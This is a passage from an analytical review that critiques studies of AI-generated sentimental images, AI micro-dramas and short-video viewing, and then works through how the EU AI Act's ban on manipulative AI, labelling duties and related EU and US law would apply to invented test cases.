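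The sampling method affected these results. Birthday wishes were the most common type of comment, at 22%, but Miskolczi had searched for the word "birthday". Religious comments made up another 17%, and seven of the 12 pages had religious names. Miskolczi aimed for a variety of themes, not a representative sample, so the percentages describe only these pages, not Facebook as a whole. Miskolczi also included only images with visible flaws, which excluded the most convincing ones.

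Miskolczi argues that the images suppress critical thinking by triggering several cognitive biases at once, but inferred these biases from people's comments and did not measure their thinking. For example, Miskolczi takes a comment that life used to be simpler and better as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. A comment hoping for an equally long marriage is taken as a sign of anchoring, in which a first impression has too much influence. People could write either comment under a genuine photograph after thinking about it carefully. Miskolczi calls the role of the biases hypothetical in the results but presents it as a finding in the abstract.

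About 5% of the comments treated the picture as fake, but some of the other commenters may also have known it was. About 8% of the comments were greetings such as "Have a nice day", which don't show whether the writer thought the picture was real, and a person can write "Amen" under an image they know to be artificial. People who recognise a fake may also scroll past without commenting.

Many commenters probably believed the people in the pictures were real. In that case the images gave them false evidence, as the retouched burger does, and their sympathy was a reasonable response to it. To test whether sentiment also makes people less careful, an experimenter could show viewers sentimental and neutral generated pictures with equally visible flaws. If viewers missed more flaws in the sentimental ones, that would suggest the feeling had interfered with their judgement. Comparing the generated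 pictures with real photographs of the same scenes would show whether using generated pictures affected how people felt.

### Older viewers of AI micro-dramas

Micro-dramas are serials made for phones, with very short episodes and many sudden plot twists. *How do AI micro-dramas lead to addictive use among older adults?* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 658 people in China aged 60 and over who had watched micro-dramas in the previous month and believed that AI had played some part in them. Its part could range from a dubbed voice to entirely generated pictures. About 41% watched mainly to relieve loneliness or stress, and 16% watched for more than two hours a day.

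The respondents rated their agreement with 27 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered how real the characters' emotions seemed, how absorbing the story was, how well the recommendations suited the respondent, whether they watched to escape their troubles, and whether they experienced "flow", a state of immersion in which people lose track of time. Four statements measured addictive use, including one about being unable to stop after watching for a long time and one about forgetting what one had meant to do.

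Li and colleagues propose that realistic emotions attract people who want to escape, that escape leads to flow, and that flow leads to addictive use. They estimate each link as a standardised coefficient, which gives the expected change in one score, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays the same. Multiplying the three links gives the strength of the chain:

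$$0.277 \times 0.247 \times 0.239 \approx 0.016$$

So a viewer who finds the emotions one standard deviation more realistic would score 0.016 standard deviations higher on addictive use by this route. This link is statistically significant but tiny, about 7% of the total of 0.227 across all routes in the model. More than half of that total is a direct link that neither escape nor flow explains.

Some of the links are hard to interpret because of how the statements are worded. One statement for addictive use is that time flies while watching, and one for flow is that the viewer loses track of time. Another flow statement is that the viewer almost did not want to stop. People who agree with the flow statements will tend to agree with the addiction statements because the two sets partly overlap. None of the four addiction statements mentions damage to health, money or relationships.

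A single tendency, such as enthusiasm for the dramas or a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, might also account for much of the pattern. All 15 correlations between the six scores lie between 0.44 and 0.54, which is roughly what we would expect if one such tendency explained about half of the variation in every score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on people's own reports can inflate such links.

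They also acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether one thing causes another, or in which direction. Good recommendations may lead people to watch for hours, but longer viewing also gives the software more information, which improves the recommendations. Loneliness could cause both heavy viewing and a fondness for characters who seem to care.

The survey had no comparison group that watched only human-made dramas, so it offers no evidence that AI made the difference. Studies that were not about AI-made content have found similar patterns. Park (2026), in *The Dark Side of AI-Driven Short-Form Personalized Recommendations*, linked feedback from recommendation software to immersion, habit and problematic viewing among South Korean students. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Short Video Addiction Tendency and Depression Among Rural Older Adults*,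 found that older people with a stronger tendency towards short-video addiction were also more depressed. Eye strain and poor sleep may help explain the association.

OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Addiction and Job Loss in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that AI dramas led to addictive viewing among elderly people and harmed their health and social lives. AI wrote the summary, and the OECD says that entries do not represent its official views. The survey by Li and colleagues does not support a claim that strong.

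### Short videos and brain areas for self-control

In a 2026 study in the journal *NeuroImage*, Tiantian Hong, Yuzheng Hu and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China scanned the brains of 56 young adults while they watched short videos. WP Tech's *Shorty wyciszają "hamulec" w mózgu. Naukowcy to sprawdzili* (2026) ("Shorts silence the 'brake' in the brain. Scientists have checked") describes the procedure. Participants watched two six-minute blocks of clips about people, animals, games and nature, and could skip any clip. The researchers classed clips that a participant finished as preferred, and clips stopped before the halfway point as unwanted.

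During engaging clips, activity fell in areas involved in self-control and rose in the visual cortex. One of these self-control areas, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, helps people notice conflict and decide when to make more mental effort, according to PsyPost. Another, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, helps them stay focused and resist distraction. The researchers also measured two brain chemicals at rest. ThePrint reports that the drop in activity was linked to levels of one of them, glutamate, which makes neurons more active.

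Lower activity in control areas may only mean that viewers had no reason to stop watching, rather than that the videos made them unable to stop, as the "brake" in the headline suggests. Someone enjoying a clip has little conflict to notice and no distraction to resist. The way the researchers sorted the clips makes this explanation more likely. They classed a clip as unwanted when the viewer decided to press a button during it, so any greater activity in control areas during those clips could come from the decision itself. A better test would interrupt people during clips they like and clips they do not, give them a task that requires self-control, and compare the results.

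The finding may also not be specific to short videos, since a good novel or a football match might reduce activity in the same areas. The researchers compared clips that people finished with clips they skipped, not generated video with filmed video or an endless feed with a single film. People watched for only twelve minutes, so the study could not test for lasting changes. Judging by its title, an earlier preprint that Hu co-wrote, *Prefrontal suppression in short-video viewing* (Su, Teng and colleagues, 2023), reported a similar effect, so confirmation by another laboratory would be valuable.

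Research on heavy users is even harder to interpret. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, a review, reports that people with problematic use have lower activity in brain areas involved in inhibiting behaviour, and takes this as a sign that they regulate their viewing less well. In *Regular Exercise Correlates With Enhanced Self‐Control and Prefrontal Function*, by contrast, the heaviest viewers had higher prefrontal activity than lighter viewers during a self-control task. They responded more slowly but just as accurately, which could mean they had to work harder.

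Both findings may be right, since relaxing in front of a video differs from doing a test. But if researchers can read both low and high activity as poor self-control, activity alone cannot show who has it. Differences between heavy and light viewers also cannot show whether heavy viewing causes poor self-control, because people who find it hard to stop may become heavy viewers.

### Experiments that change the feed

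Randomly assigning people to feeds would resolve the direction of causation. A Facebook experiment did this with ordinary posts and shifted the emotions people expressed. It shows that choosing which posts people see can influence their feelings without any generated content, though what people write is an imperfect sign of what they feel.

Li and colleagues cite work by Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) in which weakening the personalisation of short-video feeds reduced how often and how long people watched, and improved their self-regulation. This is more direct evidence about compulsive viewing than any correlation between survey answers. However, it concerns how feeds select videos, not whether AI made them.

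A platform could separate the possible causes by giving random groups of users different feeds. Some feeds would replace AI-made videos with the next-best human ones. Others would turn off personalisation, or stop after every 20 videos and ask whether the viewer wants to continue. If people watched for 60 minutes a day with the usual feed, 58 without AI-made videos and 45 with the stops, endless scrolling would have a much larger effect on viewing time than AI generation. Researchers could also ask the same people a week later whether they were glad to have spent the time that way, since viewing time alone does not measure this.

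Even this trial would miss part of the effect of AI-made videos. If human creators have already copied formulas that succeeded in those videos, people in the group without AI-made videos will still see the formulas. The trial would measure how removing AI-made videos changes today's feed, not how feeds would differ if nobody had ever made them.

### The dispute over addiction

In November 2026 an expert commission appointed by *The Lancet Psychiatry* estimated that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population. The category is much broader than feeds. According to Infobae's *Expertos piden abordar el uso problemático de internet* (2026), it includes gambling, compulsive pornography use, compulsive shopping and "cyberchondria" (compulsively searching for health information). The commission blames design features such as infinite scrolling, personalised algorithms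 and intrusive notifications.

The estimate, drawn from existing studies, depends heavily on definitions. In *Putting down your phone may have less to do with willpower*, Gajbhiye reports that figures above 10% often come from analyses that include studies from the COVID-19 pandemic, while a pre-pandemic estimate was around 7%. Fineberg, Potenza and Weinstein also give a figure of about 7%, from a meta-analysis. In one pandemic-era study, stricter criteria reduced the share from 25% to 7.9%. Gajbhiye puts problems with social media at around 5%.

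A small rate of error in a questionnaire can have a large effect on such figures. Suppose that 5% of people really have a problem, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. The share it identifies is then

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

The survey would report 14%, nearly three times the true share, and about two-thirds of the people in that 14% would have no problem. Stricter criteria reduce these false alarms but also miss more of the people who need help.

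José César Perales, an experimental psychologist at the University of Granada, criticises the commission in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un* (2026). Perales argues that the commission's members had views that were too alike, and that it cited supporting evidence selectively instead of reviewing the literature systematically. Perales mainly objects to the concept of "problematic internet use", and compares it to problematic use of the city because the internet is an environment in which people do countless different things. Gambling can be a disorder online or in a casino, and grouping it with much milder habits might make it seem less serious.

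Perales also says that the commission assumed an addiction model without establishing wide agreement that it fits. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder but not compulsive use of social media. Naomi Fineberg, who chaired the commission, and Zsolt Demetrovics, who helped steer it, re-examined the terms "internet addiction" and "smartphone addiction" in *Are you on the internet or using screen-based devices?* (Demetrovics, Czako and colleagues, 2026). People can therefore worry about the design of platforms and still doubt the word "addiction".

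Other experts accept parts of both positions. In Antena 3's *Investigadores alertan*, Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe of the University of Zaragoza notes that the commission looks at design as well as users' responsibility, but adds that nobody has shown that internet use directly causes anxiety or depression. Natalia Martín-María of the Autonomous University of Madrid supports removing infinite scrolling and autoplay.

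The word "addiction" matters for deciding who needs treatment, but less for deciding whether a feed influences people against their own wishes. Someone who watches for two hours and is glad of it resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, if they are addicted at all, while someone who keeps meaning to stop after ten minutes is more like the unwilling addict. Most people who keep watching longer than they meant to would never qualify for a diagnosis. If autoplay keeps a million of them watching for 20 minutes a day longer than they want, that adds up to about 333,000 hours a day, and an estimate of how many people have a disorder could leave out all of them.

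## What the law requires to be shown

People who watch for longer than they meant to may have a fair complaint about a feed but no legal case. In the European Union, the rule that comes closest to covering influence of this kind is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

- the system deploys techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive;
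- the techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group;
- they do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

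A case is harder to prove than it looks because all four elements must be shown. If the elements are independent, an authority that is 80% sure of each one is only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴).

### The technique

The Act doesn't define "subliminal". Most of the European Commission's examples fit the narrow sense of the word, such as images that flash past too quickly in a video to see consciously, pictures hidden inside other pictures, and sounds too quiet to notice. But the Commission also says subliminal techniques can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions. This is close to the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023. The Commission's list also includes misdirection and altering people's sense of time, so a feed that makes an hour feel like ten minutes might qualify.

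The broad reading has the same drawback as the hidden-influence account of manipulation, since almost any effective photograph could count as subliminal. Whether a picture is legal then depends mostly on the other elements.

Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting biases or weaknesses. A technique can count as manipulative even if people know about it but cannot resist it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people so anxious that their behaviour causes significant harm. Another example of manipulation is software that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

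Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", a system could fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. For example, it may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives during tuning. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam.

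### A different decision and an impaired one

It is easy to confuse making people decide differently with impairing their ability to decide. A randomised trial can show that people decided differently. In the Instagram trial of tuned landscapes, for example, the click-through rate was 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a designer's pictures. If the tuned pictures put nobody off, the share of clickers who would not have clicked on the designer's pictures is

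$$1 - \frac{0.65}{0.98} \approx 0.34$$

Any particular person who clicked would therefore probably have clicked anyway. A case could still succeed, because the Act also covers effects on groups, and an authority could rely on the total effect across the group.

But the trial doesn't show that anyone's ability to decide got worse. A clearer picture of a lake could also raise clicks, by telling people more about the lake. The European Commission says that appreciable impairment means a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Hardly anyone who looks at a tuned advertisement knows about those effects, so a strict reading would again cover a great many cases.

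The Commission takes its standard from consumer law. Authorities should consider the average member of the group that a system targets, and they do not have to prove that the system affected a certain percentage of people. If the influence is tailored to individuals, they may consider particular individuals instead. A company can't assume that the average person is perfectly rational, since the Court of Justice accepted in a 2024 case that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

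Authorities also do not have to wait for the effect to occur. It only has to be likely, given scientific knowledge and what is known about the system. Laboratory experiments could therefore serve as evidence, but a shift of two percentage points in people's choice of which picture of an omelette looks more like a cat would hardly count as substantial.

### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists factors including how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, and whether they are especially vulnerable. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Short-lived effects may too, unless they happen often.

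Small harms to many people are a difficult case. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission adds that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". On this view, 20 unwanted minutes of video a day would not qualify just because a million people watch them, though years of lost sleep might.

The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, and companies can reduce their legal risk by taking precautions. The ban does not cover techniques that are unlikely to cause significant harm, however covert they are. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Article 5(1)(a) therefore does not prohibit bypassing deliberation in itself, though some philosophers would still object to the chatbot.

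### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how the elements might work in practice.

- A lemonade company runs its pictures through an encoding model and advertises with the one that has the highest predicted activity in the brain's reward regions.
- A dating service enlarges both people's smiles during video dates and tells neither of them.
- A large platform ranks generated videos by watch time, and video makers copy the winners.

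The table lists evidence that could help to prove each element.

| Element | Lemonade advertisement | Enlarged smiles | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | The company's code and marketing plans | A comparison of the video sent with the video received | The ranking objective and internal research on its effects |
| Different decision | A randomised trial against an ordinary picture | Second dates with and without the filter | Viewing time under different rankings |
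| Impaired ability | Buyers who stop responding to price or facts | People who change their minds on learning of the filter | People who keep watching past the time they had chosen |
| Significant harm | Serious damage to health or finances | Large losses of money or serious distress | Lasting damage to sleep or mental health |

In the lemonade case, the company's aim of changing what shoppers do is the easiest thing to prove. Significant harm is the hardest, because an extra bottle of lemonade hurts a shopper very little. If the company ran an online casino, harm would be much easier to show, and the main difficulty would be proving that the picture impaired anyone's ability to decide. The casino's best defence might be that its method doesn't work, because predicted brain activity has a poor record of forecasting behaviour.

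With the dating service, deception is the easiest element to prove, because people decide whether to meet again without knowing that the software gave their partner a false smile. It would be somewhat harder to prove that the smile changes their decisions, since the speed-dating experiment with altered smiles had no dates with unaltered faces for comparison. Significant harm is again the hardest element. An authority would need something worse than a disappointing second date, such as people spending large sums to stay in touch with partners who had never been interested in them. The service could avoid most of the problem by asking both people for permission, since the Commission accepts even subliminal techniques in a language course if the learner freely agrees to them.

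For the video feed, the ranking's effect on behaviour is the easiest thing to prove. Platforms can test it on their own users, and researchers have found that people watch less when personalisation is weaker. Whether the videos are generated or filmed by people makes little difference, because the ranking software is an AI system in both cases.

Impaired ability is the hardest element to show, because someone who stays for an hour may just be having a good time. A trial that adds regular stopping points to some users' feeds would help more if it also asked people beforehand how long they wanted to watch. Suppose they plan to watch for 20 minutes, and stay for 50 with the usual feed but 25 with the stops. The platform could reasonably reply that people who stop when asked are still able to decide, but that ability is of little use if autoplay gives them no occasion to use it.

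A case about children would be easier to prove. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not require proof of an impaired ability to make informed decisions. One of the European Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. The harm must still be significant. Article 5(1)(b) can also protect older people, but loneliness does not count as a specific social situation. A younger adult who watches micro-dramas for company would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

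### Whether the threshold is too high

Article 5(1)(a) originally covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This answered an objection that a ban on hidden stimuli would miss most of the ways AI might manipulate people. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong (2024) tried to make the terms more concrete by identifying three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from research in psychology and behavioural economics, and proposed changes to Article 5 to protect people better.

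The final wording is still vague. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "appreciably", "materially" or "significant", and the Commission usually says that authorities must assess each case on its facts. This gives limited help to a company that wants to know in advance whether its pictures are legal. The harm requirement also excludes people who have a real complaint but no serious injury, such as the couple on the video date.

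The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would catch ordinary advertising. Every successful advertisement leads some people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, usually without their knowing exactly why. If the law did not require harm, the only difference between a legal advertisement and an illegal one would be whether it impaired people's ability to decide, which is very hard to measure. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The European Commission says the ban should be read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

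Other laws fill some of the gap. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it is a better tool against the restaurant with the retouched burger, and perhaps against the dating service. Audiovisual law bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications altogether, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

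That last rule suggests a compromise in which lawmakers would keep the harm requirement for techniques that people can see and drop it for hidden changes to what they see or hear. This would have little effect on ordinary advertising, since a seller can show an attractive picture without hiding anything. Secretly enlarging a smile would be illegal even if nobody could prove that it had hurt anyone. It would be difficult to define a hidden change without including every adjustment to a photograph's colours.

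### Amendments and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but, from 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans are much easier to apply than Article 5(1)(a) because nobody has to prove that an image distorted a decision or caused significant harm. A provider breaks the rules if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably can and lacks adequate safeguards.

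Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5(1)(a) since August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no one had announced any action over prohibited practices. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections in this area, which does not mean it found a violation (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), "First inspections of prohibited AI practices completed"). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as concerning the safety of general-purpose models, copyright and training data, not manipulation.

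The AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, so it would handle the video feed. National authorities would normally handle the lemonade company and the dating service. People can complain, but complaints are a poor way to discover hidden influence, because the couple on the video date don't know there is anything to complain about. An engineer at the company is more likely to know. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for insiders at companies it supervises, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), but ordinary complainants must identify themselves.

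### The duty to label

Labelling duties are easier to enforce because they don't depend on how a picture affects people. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, deepfakes have needed a label, and generated or edited content has needed a mark that software can detect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and more than 180 signatories to a voluntary code on how to comply. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

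A machine-readable mark may be invisible to the person looking at the picture. The Act requires a visible label for deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. The altered faces on the video dates would probably qualify. A generated landscape that resembles no real place might need only the machine-readable mark. Neither the mark nor the label covers tuning.

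The European Commission says that visible labels can reduce the risk of deception, but that a labelled deepfake could still fall under the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm.

### Addictive design in Europe and the United States

For large platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act may matter more than the AI Act. It bans interface designs that mislead or coerce users, and it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their design creates, including their recommender systems. Regulators can therefore examine whether a platform has dealt with a risk without proving that its design impaired a particular user's decision. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached this law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. TikTok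 can contest the finding or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

In the United States, people who say social media harmed them have mostly sued under ordinary liability law. Section 230, a federal statute, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the lawsuits target design features. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees many of these cases in a federal court in California, considered the features one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls to proceed, for example, but not claims that an endless feed was a defective design.

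In March 2026 a jury in a separate case in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded damages to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. A verdict like this can be appealed and decides only one person's claim, though thousands of similar claims were pending at the time. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had harmed her, but not whether the apps had impaired her ability to make informed decisions, which would be the hardest thing to prove against a feed under Article 5(1)(a).
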